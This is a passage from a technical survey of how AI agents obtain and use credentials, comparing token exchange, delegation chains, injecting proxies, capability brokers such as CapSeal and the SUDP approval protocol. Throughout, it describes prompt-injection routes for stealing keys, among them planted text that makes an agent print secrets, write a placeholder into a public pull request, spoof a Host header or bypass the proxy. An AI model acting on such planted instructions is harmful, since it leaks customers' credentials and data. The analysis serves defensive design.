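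Revocation also has to be handled separately, because an exchange doesn't link the old token to the new one. Cancelling Ana's token doesn't by itself cancel the agent's. A short lifetime limits the damage, and the new token in the standard's example lasts one minute. However, the program that requests the exchange in that example identifies itself with a client ID and a secret, which would be another standing secret. The standard also allows it to use a signed token instead.

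### What an identity leaves out

Even a perfect identity check reveals little about what the agent will do next. Otsuka and colleagues write that current mechanisms authenticate the container but not its content, such as the model, its instructions or the intent behind its next tool call. The import agent has the same SPIFFE ID before and after it reads a file with planted instructions. It also has the same ID whether it works for Ana or for Bob, so a service that checks only workload identity has to give both of them the same access.

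A token with `sub` and `act` identifies whom the agent acts for, but not the purpose. The scope `customer:read` covers every customer whose record Ana may read, while the complaint concerns only one. The `authorization_details` field that Vault checks can name the exact record, as long as something other than the model fills it in. Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes a related split between a SPIFFE identity for the running agent and a separate exchanged token that permits one class of action for a short period. This limits what a hijacked agent can do, but the agent can still choose a harmful action within that class.

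It is harder to say on whose behalf an agent acts when it serves a group, and there may be no single right answer. South gives the example of a finance chief who adds an agent to a chat channel. The agent can read salaries with the chief's permission, and it may reveal them to colleagues in the channel who aren't allowed to see them. The safe permissions are those that everyone in the channel shares, but no popular protocol provides a standard way to compute and enforce them.

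Technical authority can also differ from legal authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether somebody validly granted the authority. A token that names Ana records that her login was part of the exchange, but a court may still have to decide whether she agreed to what the agent did.

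### Chains of agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. Suppose the import agent asks a database agent to look up the customer's record. Token exchange can represent this by nesting one `act` claim inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana@acme.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "database-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "import-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` names the agent acting now, and the inner one names the agent that passed on the work. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a technical note, quotes the standard's rule that a service must base its decision on the top-level claims and the current actor, while earlier actors are "informational only". The nested names therefore help an investigator but don't restrict anything, so the restriction has to come from the scope.

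Each agent in a chain should pass on fewer rights than it has. The import agent needs to read the record, fetch the file and open a pull request, but the database agent only needs to read the record. The import agent can ask the authorization server for a token with fewer rights, which keeps policy in one place and makes revocation simpler but adds a network request at each hop. Alternatively, the company can use a capability token, such as a macaroon or a Biscuit. Its holder can add a restriction without contacting the issuer, and no later holder can remove it. South warns that this makes revocation much harder, because there is no clear way to tell every holder of an offline token that Ana has withdrawn her permission.

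Prakash argues that agents need the second method, and builds the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) on Biscuit tokens. In one example, an orchestrating agent starts with a budget of $5.00 and permission to use every tool. It gives a research agent $0.50 and two tools, and the research agent gives a helper $0.10 and one tool. Each agent signs the block it adds to the token, and a service rejects the chain if any block would widen the rights. Each block takes 340 to 380 bytes, and a service can check a chain of five in less than a millisecond.

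Prakash's objections to ordinary signed tokens are only partly right. Jones and colleagues state that the `act` claim in OAuth token exchange can represent a chain of delegation, although Prakash writes that the exchange leaves no record of the original chain of authorization. The standard doesn't include a signature from each agent, however, so a service that reads the nested names has to trust the server that issued the token. Prakash is right that the holder of a JSON Web Token can't narrow it, because any change breaks the signature. Within one company, the agent can instead request a narrower token from the authorization server, so this objection matters more between companies that don't share one.

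AIP also requires prior trust. A service can verify that every block has a valid signature, but it still has to decide whose first block to accept. Prakash explains that the budgets are limits for a token and that the service doesn't add up past spending. An agent with a 50-cent token could therefore spend 50 cents several times unless other software keeps count.

Prakash's security tests don't settle the comparison. AIP rejected all 600 attack attempts, while plain signed tokens stopped four of the six types of attack. They missed delegating more often than the token permits and leaving the reason for a delegation blank. Both break rules that AIP itself introduces and plain tokens don't have. A hijacked agent can also get past the second rule by writing any reason. Prakash didn't run an OAuth server or SPIRE in these tests, and he leaves a comparison with a real OAuth 2.1 system to future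 work.

To check that a hop in a chain narrows the rights, software has to compare the rights before and after it. No token format solves the problem of comparing rights between services. If one service has a scope called `customer:read` and another has `crm.view`, the names don't show which is broader. Otsuka and colleagues report that services lack a shared vocabulary for this comparison. In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company sells an authorization product for agents, found no standard profile that gives each agent in a chain a narrower, short-lived token tied to that agent, with enforcement outside the model.

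A program's identity is harder to verify outside the company that issued it. SPIRE can check a program because the company controls the machine the program runs on. An outside bank can accept the company's public keys, but it cannot inspect the machine and must trust the company's checks. South therefore considers existing methods adequate for one agent that uses many tools inside one company, but sees large gaps in them for agents that work across companies.

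### Agents that live for seconds, or for weeks

Prakash claims that SPIFFE is unsuitable for agents that exist for only a few seconds because issuing an X.509 certificate takes too long, but he gives no measurement. Judging by his own trial with two agents, the delay probably wouldn't matter often. A task took 2,749 milliseconds on average, almost all of it spent waiting for the model, so if issuing a certificate took 100 milliseconds, it would add less than 4 percent. SPIRE's helpers also fetch certificates for registered programs in advance, so a new copy of a known program can usually get one without waiting for the server.

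Prakash's claim that SPIRE requires dedicated infrastructure is better supported. A company has to run the servers and helper processes and register its programs, which is a lot of work for a small team with one agent. A new type of program also has to wait for its registration to reach the machine. He accepts that SPIFFE gives stronger guarantees than AIP for long-running programs in a Kubernetes cluster.

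Many sub-agents aren't separate programs. A framework may start one by opening another conversation with the model inside the same process. SPIRE identifies processes, so it gives the main agent and the sub-agent the same identity. AIP can tell them apart because the main agent creates a new key for the sub-agent and signs a narrower block that expires within minutes. Adding the block took about half a millisecond in Prakash's trial. However, the signature proves only that the main agent vouched for the sub-agent, and no platform has checked what the sub-agent is. If both run in one process, an attacker who can read its memory gets both keys.

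A long task can outlast the login of the person who started it. South describes an agent that spends several days or weeks preparing for a new employee's arrival, using the company's computer, personnel and benefits systems. A token tied to the manager's login would expire on the first day, so the agent needs a lasting identity of its own, with which it can keep obtaining short-lived tokens. This removes the stored key but gives the agent a standing permission in three systems, so the company has to remember to delete the identity when the work is done.

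### Services that accept only keys

Federation works only if the target accepts it, and the customer has three targets. AWS accepts the platform's token, as shown above. PostgreSQL in a traditional setup doesn't accept that token directly, but it can accept a certificate. If AWS runs the database for the customer, the database can accept a 15-minute token created with the role's temporary credentials.

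GitHub is harder to access without a stored key. Software that runs outside GitHub usually authenticates as a GitHub App, which uses a private key to get a token that lasts one hour. The company can limit that token to one repository. This is clearly better than a personal access token, but the private key is itself a standing secret that somebody has to store.

Many smaller services accept only an API key. South suggests a gateway that checks the agent's modern token and replaces it with the key the older service expects. The agent then uses federated identity, but the gateway still holds a standing secret. MCP tool servers often have the same problem. The protocol covers the connection from the agent to the tool server, but South found no full standard for how that server should then log in to GitHub or another service.

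### Standards and drafts in late 2026

A company can build most of this from approved standards if its agents stay inside its own systems. For chains of agents, and for agents that work across companies, it must rely largely on drafts. These are easy to mistake for standards because anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. A draft expires after six months unless it is renewed. Even if a working group adopts a draft for further development, it is not a standard until the IETF approves it.

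| Body | Adopted | Group work in progress | Individual drafts and discussion papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | OAuth 2.0; token exchange | OAuth 2.1 (2026); identity chaining across domains (a draft in October 2025) | AIMS; OAuth Actor Profile |
| Model Context Protocol | Authorization rules of 28 July 2026, which are optional | | |
| OpenID Foundation | OpenID Connect | Common interface for authorization decisions (in development in October 2025) | OpenID Connect for Agents; South's paper |
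| NIST | | AI Agent Standards Initiative | Concept paper on agent identity |

Two of the individual drafts address the gaps described above. AIMS combines SPIFFE identities with OAuth and adds the agent's owner to its credentials. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that the AIMS draft's security considerations section still read "TODO Security". McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. His draft would define one, but it was an individual submission due to expire on 1 November 2026.

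The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes support for authorization optional, but developers who support it over the web should follow the protocol's OAuth rules. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, these rules restrict each token to one server, so a tool server can't reuse the agent's token elsewhere, but they don't narrow rights at each hop or record delegation between agents.

The July revision also changed how agents identify themselves to a server. The older method let any program register, and South had criticized it for producing anonymous clients that nobody could trace to an accountable party. According to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, the revision deprecates that method in favour of a description that the client publishes at a web address. Raj's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* describes a separate extension, dated 18 June 2026, that lets a company's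 identity provider grant employees' agents access to approved servers.

These improvements don't apply to tool servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the agent. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, such servers should take credentials from the environment, which often means a key stored in an environment variable.

The OpenID Foundation and NIST, the United States standards agency, have mostly described the work that remains. South's paper recommends existing standards and lists open problems, but it isn't a specification developers can implement. NIST started its agent standards initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper that month. Sharma explains that it proposes adapting OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE for agents. As of April, Otsuka and colleagues found no implementation guidance in it.

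## Brokers that make the authenticated call for the agent

Leased passwords and federated sessions both give the agent or its tools a working credential. An injecting proxy avoids this by adding the credential after the request has left the agent's environment. The target receives an ordinary authenticated call.

### The case for keeping the credential out

An agent can't reveal a token it never received. An attacker can plant text telling the import agent to list its environment variables, open its `.env` file and search its memory for tokens, but none of these will contain the GitHub token. This protection works even if the model doesn't recognize the attack. It also doesn't depend on a lease expiring before the attacker acts. An attacker present during the session could immediately copy a five-minute password and use it from another computer, but can't do this with a token the agent doesn't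 hold.

The method also works with services that accept only a fixed key. GitHub receives the same header as always, so it needs no support for leases or federation. HashiCorp's *Rethinking infrastructure access in the age of agentic AI* claims that Boundary, an access product, hides even static credentials from an agent by injecting them into the agent's session. The standing secret still exists, but on a machine that doesn't run the agent's commands or treat uploaded files as instructions.

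Withdrawing access is also more effective with a proxy. If an administrator removes an agent's access to a vault's key-value store, the agent may still have a copy of the token. With a proxy, the agent never holds the token, so it loses access to GitHub as soon as the proxy stops adding the token to its requests. A proxy can also log each request the agent makes to GitHub, whereas a vault can log only that the agent fetched the token.

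Companies that make agent software increasingly recommend this design. OpenAI advises developers to keep third-party credentials outside the agent's environment and to use a broker where possible, because code written by the agent can read any secret stored in that environment. Nous Research, which makes the Hermes agent, gives the same reason in *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*. The Hermes sandbox holds substitute tokens that work only for requests sent through the proxy.

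### A pull request through an injecting proxy

Suppose the import agent has fixed the customer's problem and wants to open a pull request. The administrator has stored the GitHub token in the proxy, with a rule that allows its use at `api.github.com`. The agent's environment contains only a placeholder, `__github_token__`, as in the example from Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*. (Infisical sells software for managing secrets.) The agent's tool writes this request:

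```http
POST /repos/acme/importer/pulls HTTP/1.1
Host: api.github.com
Authorization: Bearer __github_token__
```

1. Interception. An environment variable called `HTTPS_PROXY` directs the tool's traffic to the proxy. An ordinary proxy would pass on encrypted data that it can't read. An injecting proxy instead presents its own certificate for `api.github.com`, which the tool accepts because the administrator has told the agent's environment to trust the authority that signed it. The encrypted connection therefore ends at the proxy, which can read the request.
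2. Identification. The tool also sends a session token that tells the proxy which agent is calling. The proxy rejects requests without a valid one.
3. Destination check. The proxy looks for a rule that lets this agent use a credential at `api.github.com`. Some proxies also check the method, here `POST`, and the path.
4. Injection. The proxy decrypts the real GitHub token in its own memory and puts it in place of the placeholder.
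5. Forwarding. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, checks GitHub's genuine certificate and sends the request.
6. Response. GitHub creates the pull request and replies. The proxy can search the reply for the token and remove it before the agent sees it. The sample GitHub rule in agentsh's *Policy Reference*, the documentation of a policy tool for agents, includes a `scrub_response` setting for this purpose.

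Some proxies don't need a placeholder, because they add the whole `Authorization` header or overwrite the one the agent sent. Placeholders are useful when a client won't start without something that looks like a key. The agentsh example generates one that begins with `ghp_`, like a real GitHub token, followed by 36 random characters. Placeholders also help when the key goes somewhere other than a header, as with Telegram, which puts a bot's token in the URL.

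A broker can avoid intercepting encrypted traffic by running a local endpoint. The tool sends its request to this address on its own machine, and the broker adds the credential and forwards the request to the service over an encrypted connection. This requires a tool that lets its user change the service's address. Interception works with unmodified tools, unless they use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a certificate specified in advance. The developer zekker6 advises users of a sandbox tool to skip its proxy mode for programs that pin certificates.

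For the customer's other two systems, AWS and PostgreSQL, a broker has to do more than set a header. An AWS client signs each request with the secret key, so a client with only a placeholder would produce a wrong signature and AWS would reject the request. The broker would have to sign the request itself. PostgreSQL has its own login procedure, so a broker has to log in to the database and relay the queries.

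### Why the credential needs one destination

The proxy has to tie each credential to the host that is meant to receive it. If it added the GitHub token to every request, planted text could make the agent call `attacker.example`, and the proxy would send the token to the attacker. The host rule needs as much care as a trust rule in federation. In Infisical's *Proxied Services*, the pattern `*.github.com` matches `api.github.com` but not `a.b.github.com` or `github.com` itself. A similar wildcard would be dangerous on a hosting domain where any customer can choose a subdomain and run code there.

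Even an exact rule can fail if the proxy checks one address and connects to another. A client specifies the host of a web request twice, once when it opens the connection and again in the `Host` line. A hijacked agent could open a connection to `attacker.example` and write `Host: api.github.com` inside it. If the proxy chose the credential by the `Host` line but forwarded the request to `attacker.example`, the attacker would get the token. Infisical's *Agent Vault* prevents this by fixing the destination when the connection opens, according to its launch post.

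A similar danger arises when an approved service redirects a request to another address. If the proxy follows the redirect itself and sends the same headers, it sends the token to whoever owns that address. A safer proxy passes the redirect back to the agent and checks the destination of the agent's next request as it would for any new request.

In DNS rebinding, an attacker changes the network address behind a host name after a proxy has checked the name. A proxy that verifies certificates has some protection, because the attacker's machine can't present a valid one for `api.github.com`, for example. Services that use unencrypted HTTP have no such check, but Infisical's older proxy could add credentials to requests sent to them. Infisical advised administrators to keep these services inside the same trusted network.

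A destination check doesn't help if the approved service sends the credential back. In Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works*, a developer gives Claude Code the placeholder `demo token` and asks it to call Postman Echo, a service that returns whatever it receives. Without the proxy, the placeholder comes back, but when the proxy is used and Postman Echo is on the list of approved services, the credential stored in Agent Vault comes back instead. Infisical uses this to show that injection works, and the stored value was only a demonstration credential. However, the result contradicts the company's statement on the same page that no point on the wire returns real values to the agent.

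An administrator has no reason to approve an echo service for a real key, but an ordinary service could cause the same leak with an error message that quotes the request. Removing secrets from responses helps, but a search for the exact token would miss an encoded copy or a token that the proxy has never seen. In the Hacker News discussion of Agent Vault's launch, one reader pointed out that a service's token-refresh endpoint returns a new token, which would go to the agent. A broker should therefore refresh tokens itself and block the agent's access to such endpoints.

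Placeholders create a risk that the proxy will insert the real secret where others can read it. In the GitHub example from Infisical's explainer, the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in the request. An attacker could exploit this by planting an instruction for the agent to write `__github_token__` in the pull request's description. The proxy would replace it with the real token, and GitHub would publish the token if the repository is public. Restricting the agent to approved destinations wouldn't prevent this, because the request goes to GitHub as intended. Infisical's later documentation requires the administrator to choose where the proxy may make the replacement (path, query, header or body) and describes this choice as the security boundary. For GitHub, the administrator should choose only the header.

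### The healthcare fleet and its sidecar

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) presents one of the more detailed broker designs, which came out of an audit of nine working agents at a healthcare technology company. All nine ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and each had its own virtual machine and could run shell commands. The company's subsidiaries serve large hospital networks, so a leaked key could expose patient records.

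On 11 March 2026 an auditing agent searched the nine machines for exposed credentials. It reported four problems of high severity:

| Machine | Finding |
|---|---|
| Galadriel | 12 credentials exported in `.bashrc`, a file of shell settings |
| Galadriel | OpenClaw's configuration file readable by every account on the machine |
| Boromir | The same file readable by every account |
| Gandalf | A key for Bedrock, AWS's model service, exported in `.bashrc` |

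The 12 credentials included a GitHub personal access token. The company fixed all four problems the same day by removing the exports and restricting the files to their owner. It saved backups of the edited `.bashrc` files, which would still contain the keys unless somebody cleaned them. Maiti doesn't report that the company replaced the exposed keys. Several `.env` files containing credentials, which the audit rated as medium problems, remained open.

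Restricting a `.env` file to its owner keeps out other accounts but not an agent that runs under the owner's account, so planted text could still make the agent print the file. Maiti proposes a sidecar, a second container that runs beside the agent's container on Kubernetes and holds the keys for Anthropic, GitHub and other services. To call Anthropic's model, the agent sends an unauthenticated request to `localhost:8443/v1/messages`. The sidecar adds the key, forwards the request to `api.anthropic.com` and returns the answer. It also restricts the destination, rate and size of requests.

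Network rules also limit each type of agent to a short list of destinations. Development agents, for example, can reach only Anthropic, GitHub and the project-management service Linear. The agent and the sidecar share a machine, so the agent is separated from the host's kernel by gVisor, a sandbox that handles a container's system calls. Infisical warns that two ordinary containers on one host don't provide enough isolation, because a single kernel flaw could expose the broker's secrets.

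Maiti claims that the sidecar eliminates the whole class of exposure found in the audit. The reasoning is sound for the agent's own container, but the paper reports no test. Although the abstract describes the architecture as deployed, a later section calls the Kubernetes version the "current migration target", and the newest machine image in use still kept credentials in `.env` files. The paper also describes 90 days of hardening, but its three machine images span only 34 days, from 3 February to 9 March. The audit is therefore evidence of how credentials accumulate on agents' machines, but the sidecar design is plausible and still untested.

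The auditing agent is itself a risk because it can log in to all nine machines. Maiti calls it the fleet's most valuable target and suggests that a conventional scanner might do the auditing instead. OpenClaw has since added its own broker, a proxy for outgoing requests documented in *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, but it is off by default.

### Infisical's Agent Vault

Infisical released Agent Vault as an experimental open-source project in April 2026. In July it announced a commercial successor, Agent Proxy, which it has since deprecated in favour of a new Agent Vault within its main product. The new version is still in preview. All three intercept encrypted traffic, so the agent can keep using its normal command-line tools and libraries.

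In the current version, an administrator groups services into an access bundle, and each service links a host to a credential. According to Infisical, the administrator can also limit a service to certain HTTP methods and path prefixes. For the customer's case, a bundle could allow only `POST` requests under `/repos/acme/importer/pulls`, plus whatever the agent needs to create its branch. The proxy would then block changes to other repositories even if the GitHub token allows them, so the agent would have less access than if it held the token itself.

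Path rules work less well where one address serves many purposes. GitHub's GraphQL interface, for example, receives both reads and writes as `POST` requests to one path, so the proxy would have to examine the body to tell them apart. A path rule also doesn't control what the agent writes in an allowed pull request. Some designs, such as CapSeal, go further and authorize individual operations.

The agent receives a session token for one bundle. A session can last 30 minutes, eight hours or seven days, or it can have no expiry. A session token with no expiry is a standing secret, although a thief can use it only through the proxy and can't read the stored keys with it. When an administrator revokes a session, running proxies pick up the change within 60 seconds by default. Each session belongs to the user or machine identity that created it, and the log records every request's method, host,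 path and outcome.

For databases such as PostgreSQL, Infisical offers a separate service. It opens a port on the agent's machine that the agent can connect to without a password, and a gateway at the other end logs in to the database with the real one. The session lasts an hour by default, and a company can require a person to approve it. The service's sandbox blocks the agent's access to the user's Infisical credentials.

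Agent Vault doesn't sandbox the agent. An agent can unset `HTTPS_PROXY` and connect directly, so Infisical tells administrators to block every route out of the agent's network except the proxy. Direct requests would lack the GitHub token, but they would bypass the proxy's log and its limits on destinations. The company recommends running the proxy on a separate machine. It acknowledges that running Claude Code and the proxy on one computer keeps keys out of the agent's configuration but doesn't provide isolation.

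Limiting destinations also helps protect data. By default, the deprecated Agent Proxy let requests to unlisted hosts through without a credential, so that agents could read documentation and install packages. A hijacked agent could then send customer records to an attacker's server. The current version has a policy that refuses all hosts outside the bundle, and the sample log on the product page for Infisical's *Agent Vault* shows a blocked request to `evil-exfil.io`. Blocking hosts doesn't stop the agent from putting the records in a public pull request. Infisical's Tony Dang, posting as dangtony98 in the Hacker News discussion, agreed that anyone who can use the proxy can get data through it. He described credential theft and data theft as related but different problems, and Agent Vault as a solution to the first.

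### The Corvic experiments

Kenney and colleagues, the Corvic researchers who divided credential exposure into five stages, tested their company's broker, Corvic Security Vault, on 27 September 2026. The agent's code receives the name of a connector, not a placeholder, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that connector's host. The researchers ran fixed checks in the product's Python sandbox, with expected results set in advance.

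The first experiment used a connector for FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the second used GitHub. Together they contained 16 probes in seven domains. Five probes tested whether the vault tied credentials to the right host, and one tested whether an authorized call worked. There were two probes for each of the other five domains: environment variables, files, disclosure to unrelated services, visibility of the credential to the calling code, and access to cloud credentials.

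All 16 probes gave the expected security result. In the GitHub experiment, the code supplied no `Authorization` header, but its request for the current user's details succeeded. The researchers found no credential in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or in the 12 file locations they checked. Three echo services returned no credential, and OpenAI's interface rejected requests in both experiments because they carried no authentication. Attempts to reach the Google and AWS metadata services, from which a program can obtain its machine's cloud credentials, timed out after six seconds.

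The FRED connector did not work. FRED requires its key as `api_key` in the web address, but the vault's configuration put it in an `Authorization` header, so FRED returned an error saying the key was missing. Kenney and colleagues scored function separately from security, so this failure doesn't count against the 16 passes. They report it as a warning that a central store can hold a key safely and still send it in the wrong form.

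That failure also weakens the first experiment as a security test. The researchers paired their leak checks with an authenticated call that had to succeed, because a sandbox with no network access would also pass the checks. So would a vault that never added the key, and no call in the FRED experiment showed that the vault was adding it. The GitHub experiment gives better evidence, because the vault authenticated one request and withheld the token from two echo services and OpenAI. This result covers only one connector on one day, and three requests can't establish how often the protection fails.

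The scripts didn't include a model under attack, and the researchers didn't run a prompt-injection benchmark, which they call the most valuable next step. They also didn't test redirects, DNS rebinding, token refresh or a hostile approved service, so the study doesn't cover several ways a credential could leak beyond its intended destination. They didn't verify how the vault encrypts its keys or separates one customer from another.

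Their threat scores, two of which came up earlier, cover eight threats in all:

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to an unrelated service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many rights | 20 | 15 |
| Replay of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
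| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

The largest fall is for pasted secrets, and it depends partly on users, because a vault gives them a safer place for a key but doesn't stop them from pasting it into the chat. Kenney and colleagues separately recommend software that detects and blocks pasted secrets.

The score for a connector with too many rights falls by the equivalent of only one point of likelihood or impact, because the vault changes where the GitHub token is stored but not what the token permits. If the token can write to every repository, a hijacked agent can still do so through the connector. To prevent this, the company has to obtain a narrower token from GitHub or make the broker refuse requests that the task doesn't need.

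## Authorizing one operation at a time

An injecting proxy hides the GitHub token from the import agent, but a hijacked agent can still use the token through the proxy for anything that the token and the proxy's rules allow. Several designs therefore authorize the agent for one operation, not for everything the token can do.

### Why a key is too large a permission

A GitHub token may permit thousands of different requests, while resolving the customer's complaint requires one pull request. An administrator can narrow the token in advance, but nobody knows the pull request's branch, title or text until the agent proposes it. A decision made at that point can therefore authorize much less than a rule written beforehand.

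A hijacked agent can propose any operation, but a person or a program outside the model must accept it before the agent can carry it out. Banking apps do something similar when they show a customer the payee and the amount and apply the approval only to that payment.

The argument for authorizing one operation at a time is most convincing for rare actions with serious consequences, such as a payment, a deletion or a publication. It is weaker for an agent that makes hundreds of harmless calls a day, because a person or a system has to decide whether to allow each one.

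### How CapSeal handles a request

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype broker that runs on the agent's machine and holds the agent's keys. The agent reaches the broker through MCP tools and receives a capability instead of a key. A capability is a handle that permits certain actions and works only through the broker. The import agent would use it as follows.

1. Session. The agent registers with the broker. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so another program can't simply claim to be the agent.
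2. Capability request. The agent states what it wants to do, which stored secret it needs, and within what limits. Here it asks to send `POST` requests to `/repos/acme/importer/pulls` at `api.github.com`.
3. Policy decision. The broker compares this with the company's policy and grants the capability, refuses it or demands an extra approval. If the company uses an outside policy service and that service doesn't answer in time, the broker refuses.
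4. Invocation. The agent sends the handle and the contents of the pull request, along with a sequence number, a timestamp and a random value that it may use only once.
5. Execution. The broker checks the invocation, adds the GitHub token, sends the request and removes any credentials from the reply.
6. Record. The broker adds the event to a log in which cryptography links the entries, so later changes are detectable.

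The broker accepts an invocation only if the session is active, the handle is still valid, the sequence number and random value are new, and the agent hasn't used up its quota of calls. A program that captures an invocation therefore can't replay it.

The replay checks don't stop a hijacked agent, which can write a new invocation with a new random value. Only the capability's limits then protect GitHub. The agent also writes the capability request, so planted text can make it ask for more than the task needs. The design works only if the company's policy refuses such requests.

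### Limits on web requests and remote commands

Before CapSeal's broker uses a key for a web request, it checks the method, host and path. It also limits the size of the body, accepts only approved headers and rejects any authorization header that the agent supplies. It then checks the body against a schema that lists the permitted fields and their types. Infisical's Agent Vault can limit hosts, methods and paths too, but CapSeal's schema also restricts what the body contains.

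For the customer's pull request, a schema could accept a title, a source branch, a description and `main` as the only target branch. But it would allow both a helpful description and one containing customers' records, because both are text. A size limit would only reduce how much the agent could leak at once. Even if the agent can open only one pull request, it chooses the text after the broker grants the capability, so the permission covers a kind of operation more than a specific one.

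CapSeal is stricter with SSH, the usual protocol for running commands on another machine. Programs often log in through an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents), which holds the private key and signs login requests for them. The program never sees the key, but it can still log in to any machine that accepts the key and run any command the account permits. Jin and colleagues rejected this arrangement because it is hard to control what a program does with the signatures.

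Their broker runs the remote command itself. The capability specifies the machine, the user account, the prefix the command must start with and the maximum number of arguments. It also limits the output, to 2,048 bytes in the sample request. It includes the remote machine's cryptographic key, so an impostor with the right host name can't receive the command. Companies whose tools rely on SSH forwarding would have to change them. Administrators would have to choose the command prefix carefully, because a prefix such as `sh -c` would accept an entire program as its next argument.

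### What the CapSeal tests measured

Jin and colleagues ran six scripted scenarios, three over HTTP and three over SSH. For each protocol, the scenarios were a legitimate request, an attempt to extract the key, and an attempt to use the key at a forbidden destination or for a forbidden command. They compared CapSeal with two baselines in which the agent held the secret directly.

| Measure | Each baseline | CapSeal |
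|---|---:|---:|
| HTTP key leakage | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leakage | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use, HTTP and SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate requests completed, HTTP and SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the HTTP tests, the baselines revealed the key in every trial and CapSeal never did. This supports keeping the key out of the agent, but an ordinary injecting proxy does that too. The scenarios used fixed prompts, so the baselines' disclosure rate of 1.000 doesn't estimate how often a real attacker would succeed.

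The unauthorized-use test can't show that CapSeal prevents misuse, because no attack succeeded against the baselines either. The 95 percent confidence interval for the attack success rate is 0 to 0.037 for all three systems. Preventing misuse is the main reason to prefer CapSeal to a simpler proxy, so the most distinctive part of its design remains unproven. A useful test would need attacks that succeed when the agent holds the key. The SSH leakage test has the same weakness.

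The checks take very little time. CapSeal added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, across 500 measured trials for each protocol. The trials used local targets and an SSH connection that was already open, with no live model. CapSeal was also faster than two other defenses, but Jin and colleagues had rebuilt those in simplified form from public descriptions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original products.

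### The Agent Secret Use problem

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) binds permission to the exact contents of a request. It defines the Agent Secret Use problem as how to let an agent cause an operation that requires a user's secret without giving the agent reusable authority. Reusable authority is the ability to cause more than one operation, either with the secret or with something derived from it that the service accepts. A database password that expires after five minutes still gives reusable authority, because its holder can run any number of queries in that time.

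The proposed Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) has three roles. The requester is the agent, including every tool and memory store that the model's output can influence. The authorizer, usually a person, decides whether an operation may go ahead. The custodian holds the encrypted secrets and carries out the operation. If Ana, the support engineer, is the authorizer, the protocol's seven security properties mean the following.

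| Property | What it requires in the customer's case |
|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every call traces back to an approval from Ana |
| Operation binding | Her approval of one pull request doesn't work for a different one |
| Use boundedness | Nobody can use her approval more often or for longer than she agreed |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | An attacker who controls the agent doesn't obtain the GitHub token |
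| Confidentiality under storage breach | A thief who copies the custodian's disk doesn't obtain the token |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | An attacker who reads the custodian's memory during a call doesn't obtain the token |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period doesn't expose those of earlier or later periods |

The three properties that concern Ana's approval rule out misuse, meaning operations she didn't authorize. Confidentiality under requester compromise rules out extraction. A design with these four properties solves the problem as Yu and colleagues define it. The other properties protect against attackers who can also access the custodian.

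### Approving one exact pull request

Suppose the agent has fixed the import and wants to open a pull request. SUDP would describe the operation roughly like this:

```json
{
  "act": {
    "type": "use",
    "target": "github-token",
    "scope": {
      "method": "POST",
      "url": "https://api.github.com/repos/acme/importer/pulls",
      "head": "fix-import-4812",
      "base": "main",
      "title": "Accept semicolons in customer imports",
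      "body": "Fixes the failed import in ticket 4812."
    }
  },
  "bind": { "redeemer": "acme-custodian" },
  "valid": { "expiry": 1791360300, "multiplicity": 1 }
}
```

The `redeemer` is the custodian that may act on the approval, and a `multiplicity` of 1 allows a single use. The protocol reduces this description, *o*, to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Ana signs a value that combines the hash with *r*, a random number the custodian issues for this request:

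*β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))*

*H* is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and the label prevents confusion with signatures made for other purposes.

1. Proposal. The agent's tool writes its usual request to GitHub, with a reference in place of the token. Software outside the agent turns the request into *o*, and the custodian issues *r*.
2. Review. Ana's phone displays the operation. If she agrees, she confirms with a passkey, a login key that stays inside her device and responds to a fingerprint or PIN. The passkey signs *β* and also produces the material for an unlocking key, *W*.
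3. Grant. The phone sends *o*, *r*, the signature and *W* to the custodian. It encrypts the message so that the agent can't read *W*, even if the agent delivers it.
4. Check. The custodian marks *r* as used, checks the expiry time, recalculates *β* and verifies the signature. If the agent has changed the title since Ana approved it, the signature no longer matches and the custodian refuses.
5. Unlock. The custodian uses *W* to decrypt another key, *K*, and uses *K* to decrypt the stored secrets. This is envelope encryption, as in a vault, but the unlocking key comes from Ana's passkey, so the custodian's disk isn't enough to recover the token.
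6. Use. The custodian adds the GitHub token, opens the pull request and returns GitHub's answer to the agent. It should then erase the decrypted keys from its memory.

Ana's confirmation approves the operation and unlocks the secret. But GitHub would still accept the token from anyone who obtained it another way, so the token remains a standing secret. SUDP requires companies to replace and revoke such tokens on a schedule they choose.

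The example also shows how hard it is to describe an operation completely. The field `head` names a branch, and the code on a branch can change. If the agent pushed new code after Ana approved the operation, GitHub would open a pull request containing code she hadn't seen, even though every field in the description matched. To prevent this, the description would also have to name the exact commit, and the custodian would have to check that the branch still pointed to it.

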